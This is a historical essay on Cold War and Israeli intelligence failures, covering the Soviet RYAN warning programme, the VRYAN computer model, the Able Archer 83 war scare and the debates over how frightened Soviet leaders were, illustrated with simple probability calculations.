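Oren argues that the commission deliberately protected the politicians. Its instructions covered the intelligence, the army's readiness and the first days of fighting, but left out Meir's diplomacy. He adds that one of its members, the former chief of staff Yigael Yadin, asked Meir's associates before joining whether she would make him a minister. Oren thinks the fatal assumption was that Israel's small regular army could stop an attack on both fronts under any circumstances. Political leaders shared this assumption, so they felt less need to mobilise or negotiate.

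Suppose calling up the reserves does 1 unit of harm, and being attacked with the reserves still at home does 50 units more harm than being attacked with them in position. Mobilising then makes sense whenever the chance of war is above 1 in 50, or 2%. If leaders believe the regulars will hold, they might estimate the extra harm at only 5 units, and should then mobilise only if the chance of war exceeds 20%. A "low probability" of war could justify mobilising in the first case and waiting in the second.

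The commission's findings partly support Oren. The commission concluded that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week because of the size of the enemy forces, and a large one by Friday even if their intentions were still unclear. With enemy forces ready to attack, Israel had reason to mobilize without knowing what Sadat had decided. The conception explains why analysts dismissed the evidence of his intentions, but overconfidence in the regular army better explains why Israel risked so much on the analysts' judgment.

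After the war, Military Intelligence set up a department, which became known as the Devil's Advocate, to argue against prevailing assessments. It still existed on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, surprised Israel with a mass attack. The Israeli army's inquiry, summarised publicly in February 2025, found that intelligence officers had believed Hamas was deterred and did not want a full-scale war. They had obtained a Hamas plan for a large assault but thought the group could not carry it out. The department did not prevent Israel from again trusting an assumption about an enemy's intentions over evidence of its preparations.

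## The Soviet RYAN programme, 1981 to 1991

Soviet intelligence spent most of the 1980s looking for signs of a nuclear attack that was not coming. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB (the Soviet security and intelligence service), told a conference of senior officers that the new American administration under Ronald Reagan was actively preparing for war and might launch a nuclear first strike. Finding signs of such a strike became the KGB's top priority, and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, joined the search. The programme took the name RYAN from the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack".

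Much of the early information about RYAN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who spied for Britain. In 2014 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published 233 pages of translated documents from the Stasi, the East German Ministry of State Security. Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, who introduce the documents in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board and usually known as the PFIAB report, adds a description of the computer model behind the programme. The US government declassified the report in 2015 with many of its sources blacked out.

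### The fear of another 1941

Germany invaded the Soviet Union by surprise in June 1941, after Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings. The war killed more than 20 million Soviet citizens, and the Soviet leaders of 1981 had lived through it. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff, wrote in 1982 that surprise had played some part in that war and was becoming a factor of the greatest strategic importance.

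Soviet leaders also had practical reasons to worry. According to the PFIAB report, a surprise attack would have caught most Soviet bombers on the ground and most missile submarines in port, and the leadership might have had no more than ten minutes to decide on a response. Soviet radars of the late 1970s could give about 13 minutes' warning of American ICBMs. New radars and satellites raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983. But NATO was about to deploy the Pershing II, an American medium-range missile, in West Germany, and the Soviets calculated that it would leave Moscow only about eight minutes.

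Those calculations overestimated the missile's range. Sources in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, put the Pershing II's range at 2,500 km. The board puts it at 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned sites.

Soviet officials began to suspect American intentions before Reagan took office. In October 1980 a GRU document described a nuclear directive signed by President Carter as a step towards a sudden pre-emptive strike. Later that year Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, reportedly told officers that the Communist Party had warned the intelligence services not to overlook the possibility of an American missile attack.

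### Orders and fortnightly reports

An institute inside the KGB had to work out what officers should look for. Andropov gave it until November 1981, although it asked for more time, and some officers in the field thought the haste led to poorly conceived requirements. In 1982 Moscow sent formal instructions to its stations in the United States, and within a month it sent a shorter version for Western Europe. The PFIAB report lists some of what officers had to find out, including NATO's war plans and the airfields serving the president's flying headquarters. The list also includes movements of money and gold on Wall Street and of fine jewellery and rare paintings, presumably because rich people might move their valuables before a war.

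When the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev died that November, at least two Soviet missions abroad put their intelligence officers on alert. Until his funeral, the officers watched American military and civilian buildings for signs of mobilisation. The board took this as evidence that Moscow feared the United States would exploit the change of leader.

In February 1983 the KGB sent London and other stations in NATO countries a "permanent operational assignment". The London version, which Gordievsky later published, set seven immediate tasks and thirteen longer-term ones. Officers were to identify evacuation sites, check blood banks' stocks, and watch the heads of churches and banks and the people and places involved in nuclear decisions.

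Moscow expected NATO to strike 7 to 10 days after a preliminary decision to attack, but it asked for routine reports only every two weeks. If NATO had decided at a random point in those two weeks, the next routine report would have arrived too late about 30% to 50% of the time. The system therefore depended on officers reporting urgent signs at once, which was difficult when they relied on prearranged meetings and hidden packages to communicate with their agents. In 1984 the KGB gave the Stasi new encryption equipment for selected agents, partly to solve this problem.

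Stations had to file the fortnightly report even when they had nothing new. According to the board, the KGB had never before required such "negative" reports.

### Car parks, blood banks and cattle

By October 1983 the KGB's institute had filled seven binders with possible signs of an attack. *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), a KGB summary that Moscow gave to the Stasi, sorts them into five areas. It includes both signs that would be rare without a crisis and signs that have many ordinary causes.

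| Area | Rare without a crisis | Many ordinary causes |
|---|---|---|
| Political | The president moves to a nuclear shelter | Many official cars stand in the White House car park; officials leave balls and dinners early |
| Military | Crews load nuclear weapons onto aircraft that are not normally on alert | Bases post extra guards or restrict leave |
| Intelligence services | Western embassies in the Soviet Union suddenly destroy large numbers of documents | Police watch Soviet citizens more closely |
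| Civil defence | Governments evacuate the families of soldiers | Broadcasters promote blood donation; large museums close |
| Economy | Leading banks move their headquarters to wartime sites | Factories fill their stores of fuel; farmers slaughter livestock and store the meat |

Some of the intelligence work was good. Jones, a nuclear historian, thinks the full list makes RYAN look more rational than the shorter one Gordievsky published. He points out that the watchers had identified two aircraft designed to let the president command a nuclear war from the air.

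But Fischer, a retired CIA officer, calls the scheme anachronistic. Slaughtering cattle en masse and stockpiling oil make sense for a country that expects weeks of mobilisation, as in 1941. The Warsaw Pact would also have prepared this way, so looking for the same signs in the West was mirror-imaging. The United States and its allies kept about a third of their nuclear forces permanently ready to fire and could have used them without such preparations.

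The KGB knew about this weakness. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records a briefing that Lev Shapkin, a deputy head of KGB foreign intelligence, gave in East Berlin in August 1984. Shapkin said that a decision to attack would not necessarily produce all the signs on the list, because so many Western weapons were always ready. He wanted to cut the list to the preparations that an attack required, and he wanted agents who could obtain the actual decision or the plans.

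The West also had no way to look peaceful on many of the ordinary signs. According to the catalogue, museums may close "under the pretext of repair work" and troops may stay in training areas under the pretext of an exercise. In a well-designed system, evidence of a genuine repair or a routine exercise would lower the estimated chance of an attack, but here an innocent explanation could look like part of the deception.

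Other signs could be reactions to Soviet behaviour. The list includes tighter surveillance of Soviet offices, expulsions of their staff, demonstrations outside them and press statements that Soviet policy was becoming more aggressive. KGB officers who waited outside ministries at night to count lighted windows gave the local police good reason to follow them. After Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, killing everyone aboard, angry headlines and protests were likely whether or not NATO was planning an attack.

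### What the East Germans added

The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, headed by Markus Wolf, had many agents in West Germany and some inside NATO headquarters, and the KGB valued its information highly. But the branch did most of its work on RYAN after the tensest period. Its leaders were still discussing how to organise the search in August 1984, and it was February 1985 before Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, ordered the whole ministry to look for signs of a surprise attack (Order 1/85).

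The KGB was also still building its own organisation for RYAN in July 1984, when it created a new division to coordinate the search. It set aside 300 posts for the programme, 50 of them in this division. It planned to keep two officers on duty around the clock and to require monthly reports from selected stations. Officers abroad would receive a few general tasks instead of the full list, partly for secrecy and partly, as Wolf noted, to avoid "boilerplate language". This reform was sensible because an officer who has read the list of suspicious signs can easily write a report that contains them.

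By spring 1986, according to the Stasi's *Report on Development and Achieved State of Work Regarding Early Recognition* (1986), the East Germans covered 226 of the catalogue's 292 signs, or 77%, "though to varying degree". Their coverage was weakest in the most important areas. They needed better sources on political and military leaders, and they had no reliable way to check on American strategic nuclear forces.

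More coverage also meant more opportunities for false alarms. Suppose each of the 226 signs appears by chance in 1 quiet week out of 100, independently of the others. At least one will then appear in about 90% of quiet weeks:

1 − 0.99²²⁶ ≈ 0.90

An analyst could handle this by asking whether many more signs than usual had appeared. The Stasi's report likewise states that officers can judge unusual events only against a continuously monitored normal situation. But it also proposes additions to the catalogue that make a normal situation hard to define. They include both increases and decreases in transit travel between West Germany and West Berlin, and in the number of officers at Western intelligence stations. Another is that Western intelligence services keep to their usual routine when other changes would lead one to expect more activity. If an increase, a decrease and no change can each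 count as a sign of attack, they barely help an analyst distinguish an attack from peace.

The Stasi planned to pick out "key indicators" in 1986, five years after Andropov's speech. Fischer finds no evidence that either service ever ranked the signs, gave them numerical weights or decided how many should set off an alarm.

The agents inside NATO might have corrected some of these mistakes. They supplied detailed knowledge of the alliance's alert procedures, which NATO had designed to defend against a Warsaw Pact attack. The KGB and the Stasi accepted that this was their purpose but concluded, correctly, that the same procedures could serve an attack. The security dilemma is hard to escape even with agents inside the other side, because the capabilities they report can serve either purpose.

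### The computer that measured Soviet strength

While officers counted cars, the KGB used a computer model in Moscow to track a slower danger, a change in the balance of power with the United States. The PFIAB report says the KGB began work on the model in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. It was called VRYAN, with the V standing for the Russian word for "surprise". The KGB had told the Politburo, the committee that ruled the Soviet Union, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model.

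The model used a database of 40,000 weighted factors, reportedly based on what Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the budget, labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The model combined military, economic and political strength into one number. It set American strength at 100 and expressed Soviet strength as a percentage of that.

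The experts behind the model believed that the Soviet Union would be safe from an American first strike at a score of 60, and that 70 would provide a comfortable margin. They treated 40 as the critical threshold, below which the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45.

According to a heavily censored passage, the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of falling below 40. But the board found no sign that the model was linked to military operational plans, or that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on its results. It therefore seems unlikely that falling below 40 would have triggered an attack automatically.

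Ordinary economic growth could set off the model's alarm without any evidence that the United States wanted war. Suppose the Soviet Union starts at 60 and its strength stays constant while American strength grows by a third. The score drops to 60 / 1.33, or about 45. If American strength then grows 3% a year faster than Soviet strength, the score reaches 40 in about four years.

The analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it became decisively superior, so they inferred intention from capability. American superiority in the late 1940s, when the Soviet Union had few or no nuclear weapons, had not led to an attack. The threshold of decisive superiority also fits Fearon's account of preventive war, with the Soviet Union as the declining state. A Soviet leader who believed the model had reason to fear waiting, even if every report from abroad was reassuring.

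It is uncertain how much Soviet leaders relied on VRYAN. They reportedly received results once a month, and the board suspected that a seemingly scientific number would appeal to them because almost all had trained as engineers. According to the Stasi documents, however, the KGB was still revising its plans for computers that could process RYAN reports in August 1984, and Shapkin warned the East Germans from Soviet experience that such projects might never work. The board's account and the Stasi documents are compatible if VRYAN scored national strength while a separate system for processing reports from abroad remained unfinished.

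### How one rumour becomes three reports

Gordievsky described RYAN as a vicious circle. Moscow required officers to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more. The PFIAB report supports part of this account. None of the political officers who worked on RYAN in London believed an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station might be partly to blame, because it had sent alarmist reports to satisfy Moscow's demands.

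To see how much harm such reports can do, suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the adversary is preparing an attack. A British newspaper then reports that hospitals are appealing for blood, a story that is 18 times more likely before an attack than in a quiet week. As with the single indicator earlier, the chance of an attack rises to only about 1.8%.

Now suppose KGB officers in London, Bonn and Brussels all read the story, and each sends it to Moscow without naming the newspaper. An analyst who takes the three reports as independent multiplies the odds by 18 three times:

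18 × 18 × 18 / 999 = 5,832 / 999 ≈ 5.8

Odds of 5.8 to 1 are a probability of about 85%. The correct probability is still 1.8%. Once the newspaper had printed the story, the officers would have sent it whether or not an attack was coming, so the second and third reports should leave the odds unchanged.

Pressure to send reports makes even the first one weaker evidence. If an officer sends something alarming in 95% of the fortnights before an attack but also in 80% of quiet ones, his report is only about 1.2 times as likely before an attack, and should raise the probability of an attack from 0.1% to about 0.12%. An analyst in Moscow who does not know that the officer is writing to meet a demand may give the report far more weight.

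The negative reports should have helped to correct this. The indicator in the earlier example would be absent in 95% of quiet weeks but in only 10% of weeks before an attack, so the absence of two such independent signs outweighs the presence of one. It is not known whether anyone in Moscow weighed the reports this way. The KGB seems to have worried more about missing an attack than about raising a false alarm. In a September 1984 letter quoted by History News Network, its chairman, Viktor Chebrikov, wrote that the agency's most important task was "not to miss the real threat of a nuclear strike".

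American agencies may have unintentionally added to the confusion. The FBI told the board that agencies running some double-agent operations had passed the Soviets material about military programmes and strategies that could suggest plans for a pre-emptive attack. KGB analysts could not easily tell that this material was part of an American operation, and they may have seen it as independent support for the stations' reports.

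### Whether the leaders believed it

The board concluded that key Soviet leaders genuinely feared a sudden American attack. It relied partly on changes in the armed forces that would have been an expensive way to make propaganda. From May 1981, for example, the navy wanted submarines under repair to be ready to launch missiles within 48 hours instead of eight days, although lower-ranking officials reportedly thought this unrealistic. This is good evidence that military leaders took the threat of surprise attack seriously, but weaker evidence that they expected one soon, since preparing submarines more quickly was also a reasonable response to faster American missiles.

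Andropov sounded calmer in private than to his officers. He told Mielke in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. "They are not building factories and palaces in order to destroy them," he said. He thought the Americans wanted enough superiority to force the Soviet Union to give way without a fight, though he added that he might be wrong. In May 1983 the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told the Politburo that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason, and that their allies would oppose a first strike.

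The order of events suggests that RYAN did not create the fear. Kryuchkov passed on the party's warning months before Andropov announced the programme, and more than a year before most stations received their instructions. The computer model may be an exception, because it was already running in 1979. Once the reports began to arrive, they could have kept the fear alive or made it worse. Historians cannot easily test this, because the monthly KGB summaries in the Wilson Center's collection begin only in August 1986. When Jones wrote, no report was available from November 1983, when a NATO exercise caused Soviet alarm.

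Wolf and his officers considered RYAN a burdensome waste of time, and some of them suspected that Mielke used it to expand his own power. Fischer notes that the East Germans took several years to compile their list and more than a year after Order 1/85 to set up their situation room. This slow pace does not suggest that they expected an imminent missile attack. But this evidence comes mainly from sceptical East Germans in the middle of the decade, so it may not reflect the mood in Moscow in 1983.

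RYAN reporting continued after the danger had faded. In October 1986 Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik, and American officials then consulted their NATO allies about the talks. *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* (1986), a monthly KGB report on signs of a surprise nuclear attack, listed these consultations. The latest such report in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Project RYaN* dates from April 1989. Vadim Bakatin, who became the KGB's last chairman in 1991, dismissed RYAN as window dressing that had been reduced to regular reports that some country did not intend to drop nuclear bombs in the next few days.

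Both views can be partly right, since a threat that leaders fear can become routine paperwork for their subordinates. The reports may still have affected leaders who did not know how reluctantly officers had written them. Schaefer, a historian of the Cold War, thinks it plausible that the growing programme increased Soviet anxieties and that these anxieties contributed to Gorbachev's turn towards disarmament. If so, RYAN eventually helped reduce the danger it had exaggerated, though Gorbachev also had strong economic reasons to want fewer weapons.

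## Able Archer 83 and the discovery of Soviet fear

In November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which officers practised requesting and receiving permission to use nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence routinely watched the exercise, but this time the Soviet armed forces responded with preparations that American analysts had previously seen only during real crises. For years afterwards, officials in London and Washington argued about whether Soviet leaders had thought the United States might attack, an idea that many of the Americans found absurd.

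### An exercise that looked more like a war

Able Archer 83 was a command-post exercise, in which headquarters exchange messages about forces that mostly stay where they are. It came at the end of Autumn Forge 83, a months-long series of NATO manoeuvres that rehearsed a conventional war in Europe. In the scenario, the war against an imaginary "Orange Pact" then turned nuclear, and NATO's military headquarters consulted groups of officers in London and Washington.

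Accounts differ on the dates of the exercise. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board dated it 7 to 11 November. A British report of March 1984, quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), dated it 2 to 11 November, possibly because it counted the messages that NATO sent beforehand.

Those messages were among the new features. In earlier years, the simulated forces had started at General Alert. In 1983, the messages moved them there on paper from normal readiness, through several stages of alert. According to the British report, NATO had also substantially changed its procedures and message formats for going from conventional to nuclear war, and sent more messages from headquarters to subordinate units. Soviet eavesdroppers who knew the earlier exercises could have noticed the unfamiliar formats and a gradual build-up like the one they expected before a real war.

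The board heard that American crews had practised handling nuclear warheads and had taxied aircraft out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds, from NATO and US Air Force records, that commanders moved from their permanent war headquarters to an alternate one and that participants repeatedly called B-52 bomber flights nuclear "strikes" by mistake. Earlier in Autumn Forge, the United States had flown 19,000 soldiers to Europe on 170 flights under radio silence, which an attacker might also use to hide reinforcements.

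NATO had announced Able Archer, but the announcement could do little to reassure Moscow, because the KGB had warned its officers in February 1983 that NATO would probably disguise a nuclear attack as manoeuvres or training. Warsaw Pact exercises always showed NATO attacking out of a large training manoeuvre before its forces were fully ready, and the Pact's own plans for a pre-emptive attack on NATO worked the same way. Soviet planners were mirror-imaging, or assuming that NATO would act as they would, although Egypt had in fact hidden an attack behind an exercise in 1973.

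Soviet leaders also had recent reasons for suspicion. In April and May 1983, American warships rehearsed an all-out war against Soviet forces in the Pacific, and navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on the island of Zeleny. According to an official history quoted by the National Security Archive (2018), earlier American flights towards Soviet airspace "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did." The Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, responded to the mock raid by ordering his forces to shoot down intruders. On 1 September they shot down a Korean airliner, which they had mistaken for a spy plane.

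By November the first Pershing II missiles were about to arrive in West Germany. Andropov was seriously ill, and he was probably the only person who could immediately authorise the use of Soviet nuclear weapons.

### How Soviet forces responded

According to the PFIAB report, Soviet military preparations began on 20 October, well before the exercise. From 4 to 10 November, Soviet air units stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to have as many aircraft as possible available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would deliver them. Some forces went on 30-minute readiness around the clock and received priority targets.

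Soviet aircraft also flew over 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during previous Able Archers. They searched the Norwegian, North, Baltic and Barents Seas, probably to see whether the US Navy was moving forward. On 8 or 9 November, the KGB told its stations in Western Europe to report on the increased alert status of American bases and to look for signs of an impending nuclear attack. The GRU sent similar orders.

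In its order, the KGB assumed that American bases had raised their alert. Moscow may have mistaken simulated alert messages for real ones. The bases also had a reason to tighten security that was unrelated to the Soviet Union, since a bomb had destroyed the US Marine barracks in Beirut on 23 October.

Leonard Perroots, the senior intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe during the exercise, wrote in a January 1989 memorandum that the alert of the Soviet 4th Air Army in Poland "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons." Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets* that the Soviet Union also had fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany.

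The alert had evidently ended by 11 November. That day the Soviet defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, told senior officers that "no enemy intrigues will catch us unawares."

The early start suggests a planned precaution against an exercise whose approximate dates Moscow knew, rather than a panic over something overheard that night. Some of the activity may also have followed from an October 1983 directive that required air units to load one nuclear weapon within 25 minutes and two within 40. The 4th Air Army had apparently practised this in October during an inspection by Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the General Staff. But such a drill does not explain the extra reconnaissance flights or the KGB's urgent telegrams.

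American analysts noticed little of this at the time. The stand-down overlapped with the holiday for the Russian Revolution on 7 November, so it did not look strange at first. It had lasted nearly a week before the analysts saw fully armed fighters on alert in East Germany, and they learned its full extent only two weeks after the exercise ended.

### Perroots and the alert that NATO did not raise

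When American intelligence detected that some Soviet air units had raised their alert, Perroots recommended that American forces not raise theirs. The board called this a "fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". He and his colleagues had received no guidance on what the Soviet behaviour might mean, and the commanders on the scene did not know of any unusual tension between the superpowers.

Perroots did not know the full extent of the Soviet nuclear preparations, or that Soviet commanders might be preparing because they feared an attack. Knowing the extent of the preparations would have given him a stronger reason to put American aircraft on alert, but also knowing about the possible fear would have given him a strong reason not to. Better intelligence about Soviet capability could therefore have made him more likely to escalate if he lacked a good model of what the Soviets believed about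 American intentions.

In his memorandum, Perroots asked what might have happened if American forces had begun their own precautionary preparations. Two senior CIA officials replied that his concerns about Washington's support for commanders were legitimate. They wrote that, without better warning, another officer in his position might recommend an alert "that could have serious escalatory consequences".

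A CIA study of Warsaw Pact thinking found that Soviet doctrine gave great weight to delivering the first mass nuclear strike and strongly favoured pre-emption. The Pershing II's speed gave Moscow a further reason to strike first if it judged that NATO was about to use nuclear weapons. Moscow could have taken an American alert during Able Archer as confirmation that NATO was about to do so.

Escalation was still far from certain. American forces had gone on worldwide alert in October 1973, near the end of the Yom Kippur War, and the Soviet Union did not attack. But Soviet leaders could see that the superpowers' open dispute over the Middle East was an obvious reason for that alert, whereas they would have had to guess at the reason for one in 1983.

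### London's warning and Washington's disbelief

Oleg Gordievsky, the KGB officer in London who spied for Britain, had some of the information Perroots lacked. He told the British about Moscow's orders to look for signs of a nuclear attack and about the fear behind them. By March 1984 the British government was worried enough that its ambassador in Washington raised the matter with Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official.

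The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Moscow was running a massive propaganda campaign, and one of its officers gave Eagleburger a sceptical account intended to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the British Foreign Office wanted to make President Reagan soften his language and delay the new missiles. Although the British were allies, they had a possible reason to exaggerate, which made their warning hard to trust, like a rival's threat in the bargaining example.

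British concern led the American agencies to review the evidence. On 18 May 1984 they issued a Special National Intelligence Estimate, which the National Security Archive (2013) has published with parts blacked out. They stated "strongly" that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent conflict with the United States. They judged that the Soviet alarm was propaganda meant to discredit American policy, and that each unusual military action had its own purpose, which was enough to explain it.

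Their two main reasons were that Soviet forces as a whole had not gone on combat readiness and that, in private diplomatic exchanges over the previous six months, Soviet officials had shown no fear of an attack. The National Security Archive objects that Andropov had told Averell Harriman, a former American ambassador, that the Reagan administration might be nearing a "dangerous 'red line'", but he said this in June 1983, before the six-month period. A better objection is that frightened leaders may hide their fear, since admitting that they feel vulnerable could invite an attack.

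The same problem affects the argument about military readiness. Leaders who expect an attack may avoid a general mobilisation because it could provoke the enemy, and Soviet commanders did order many of their steps to be taken in secret. Imagine that analysts start with a 30% chance that Soviet leaders fear an imminent attack. They then see no general mobilisation, which unafraid leaders would never order. If frightened leaders would mobilise nine times out of ten, the chance that they are frightened falls to about 4%:

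0.3 × 0.1 / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) ≈ 0.04

If frightened leaders would mobilise only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%:

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18

The estimate was therefore only as reliable as the analysts' idea of how a frightened Soviet leadership would behave, and they had little to base it on. They admitted having inadequate information about how Moscow read American exercises. A joint Pentagon and CIA assessment, completed three days after Able Archer, had been franker, acknowledging an implicit assumption that Soviet assessments resembled American ones and stating that "we do not know what would convince them" that an American strike was imminent.

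CIA director William Casey sent Reagan a different view on 19 June. His warning staff had collected what he called "a rather stunning array of indicators". The Soviet Union had delayed troop rotations, stopped lending army trucks for the harvest and called up more reservists. Casey argued that these measures made the Soviet expressions of concern more credible because they were expensive, which bluster normally isn't.

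This reasoning, which Fearon applies to threats, is used here to judge whether a rival's fear is real. But the sacrifices show only that Soviet leaders wanted to be less vulnerable, possibly in case of a war some years away. The next day, two of the officials who wrote the estimate advised Casey to tell colleagues that he had not meant to suggest any immediate danger, and in August the agencies repeated their conclusion in almost the same words.

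After Gordievsky escaped from Moscow to Britain in 1985, American agencies received a much fuller report from him, with documents from KGB headquarters. Their opinions still kept changing. In December 1987 they judged that top Soviet leaders on the whole had not seen a surprise attack in peacetime as a serious prospect. In 1988, after new information about the KGB's computer model, they accepted that high-level fear had driven the Soviet search for signs of attack. They put this finding in a tightly restricted annex that was not meant for policymakers.

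### The board's verdict

Perroots sent his memorandum just before he retired, and it led to the board's investigation. The board reviewed hundreds of documents, conducted more than 75 interviews and reported in February 1990. It had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it thought that at least some of their forces had been preparing to pre-empt or counterattack a NATO strike. It warned that the United States might have inadvertently put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger."

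The board was less certain how deep the fear went. It acknowledged that American intelligence had found no large-scale Warsaw Pact preparations, and it described its account as only a plausible interpretation. It suggested that the mixed Soviet response might reflect uncertainty in Moscow about American intentions.

Its main criticism was of the analysts' method. It called for analysts to set out each plausible explanation with its likelihood and the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Suppose that ignoring a real Soviet fear would do 50 units of harm, while taking precautions against an imaginary one, such as scaling back an exercise, would do 5. Precautions make sense if the chance that the fear is real exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9%. In the earlier example, analysts who put the chance at 4% should carry on as before, and those who put it at 18% should take precautions, although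 both groups think the fear is probably not real.

If an estimate gives only the most likely explanation, the people who have to decide can't see this difference. The numbers are invented, and precautions may have done more harm than this in 1984, because NATO was trying to show that Soviet pressure could not stop its missiles. But even if they did 20 units of harm, precautions would be worthwhile above a probability of about 29%.

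### How close it came

Nate Jones, who led the National Security Archive's efforts to obtain the records, and his colleagues argue that the danger was real. They give most weight to the PFIAB report because it was written with access to all the American intelligence files. The historian Simon Miles disputes this account in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). Using archives from former Warsaw Pact countries, he argues that RYAN was far from operational in November 1983 and that the Pact's observers watched Able Archer calmly. Mark Kramer, a Cold War historian at Harvard, also does not consider the episode a crisis.

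Two other kinds of evidence support the sceptics. The publicly available Politburo minutes do not mention Able Archer or fears of a Western attack. Gregory Pedlow, the chief historian at NATO's military headquarters, found that none of the senior participants remembered a war scare or an unusual Soviet reaction.

Neither the Soviet minutes nor the NATO participants' accounts are conclusive. Andropov was governing from his hospital bed, where he summoned advisers and generals, so the most important conversations may not have been recorded. NATO participants might not have known about the Soviet reaction, since Perroots's command saw only part of it.

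The testimony of Soviet officials points both ways, often within a single interview. The National Security Archive has collected several of these accounts.

| Official | Signs of alarm | Signs of calm |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Yesin, missile forces | Nuclear units went on combat alert, with updates on the exercise every six or eight hours | Knew that NATO was holding an exercise; less tense than 1962 |
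| Sergei Akhromeyev, General Staff | Called Autumn Forge one of the most dangerous NATO exercises | Felt no immediate threat of war |
| Andrian Danilevich, General Staff | Remembered "frightening situations" in 1983 | The staff never sensed an immediate threat; the KGB may have exaggerated |
| Gelii Batenin, General Staff | Recalled no tenser period since 1962 | Did not personally fear imminent war |
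| Vitalii Kataev, Central Committee adviser | Regarded the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period" and helped organise night shifts | |

Akhromeyev also said that he did not remember Able Archer, but he may not have recognised the name, because Soviet officers generally knew the whole series of manoeuvres as Autumn Forge. All the officials in the table spoke years later, when they knew that no attack had come, and they may have remembered being calmer than they were.

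Evidence from the time is rarer. On 19 November 1983 Ustinov wrote in *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. He was writing for the public, so this could have been propaganda. In February 1984 an article in a confidential General Staff journal repeated his warning and analysed Able Archer by name. Its readers were Soviet officers, so it is better evidence of a real professional worry, though it does not show that anyone expected an attack during the week of the exercise.

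The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. The National Security Archive accepts that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. Yesin said that his units were on combat alert but never came close to launching, though Soviet officers could not rule out a NATO strike. The best reading of the evidence is that Soviet commanders thought Able Archer was very probably an exercise and prepared in case it was not.

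That would have been a sensible way to treat a small chance of a catastrophe, but it left nuclear weapons closer to aircraft than usual while the other side did not understand why. The main danger was what might have happened next, such as an American alert, an accident or a false report. Historians can establish what the Soviet Union did much more easily than how it would have reacted to such an event.

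### Records that remain closed

Both sides of the argument lack some of the most important evidence. Censors have blacked out most of the intercepted communications in the PFIAB report. The board wrote that the exercise would have looked even more harmless without one piece of the intelligence now blacked out. Two Soviet reactions to Able Archer also remain redacted in the May 1984 estimate. According to Jones and his colleagues, the British government has released only the first page of its report *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO*. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well the intercepts support the board's conclusions.

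The State Department published Perroots's memorandum in February 2021 in its official documentary history of American foreign policy (National Security Archive, *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”*, 2021). The Archive then sued for the CIA's original copy, because the Defense Intelligence Agency, which Perroots had led, had apparently lost its own. In October 2022 a federal judge let the CIA withhold the text that the State Department had already published. The National Security Archive (2022) called the ruling Kafkaesque, and an appeals court upheld it in 2024.

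The whole volume disappeared from the State Department's website in 2022 and returned in January 2025 without the Able Archer material, according to The Daily Beast's *State Department Deletes Records About Risk of Accidental Nuclear War*. Jones's November 2025 Washington Post article, republished by Reader Supported News as *State Department Erases 15 Pages of Nuclear History*, reports that officials replaced 15 pages with a brief note that gives no reason for the removal.

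A State Department official told the newspaper that two courts had upheld withholding the information. The National Security Archive replies that the courts ruled only on the CIA's copy and did not order anyone to remove published pages. Jones was not a neutral reporter, because he had helped bring the lawsuit, but the official confirmed the removal. The removal has done little to keep the contents secret, because the Archive has republished all 15 pages.

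### Reagan considers that Moscow might be afraid

On 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them, without being soft, that nobody intended to attack. He and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had been discussing a small group of experts who could help open new channels to Moscow. Two days earlier, they had discussed a direct line of contact outside the bureaucracy.

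Reagan was revising his model of what Soviet leaders believed about the United States. In his memoirs, *An American Life* (1990), he wrote that he and many colleagues had at first assumed the Russians considered an American first strike unthinkable. He was surprised to learn how many senior Soviet officials were "genuinely afraid of America and Americans."

Able Archer probably did not cause the change. On 18 November, American agencies did not yet know the full extent of the Soviet alert, and no President's Daily Brief from the period mentioned it. The same diary entry also describes a sobering briefing on American plans for nuclear war, which gave Reagan another reason to think about the subject that day.

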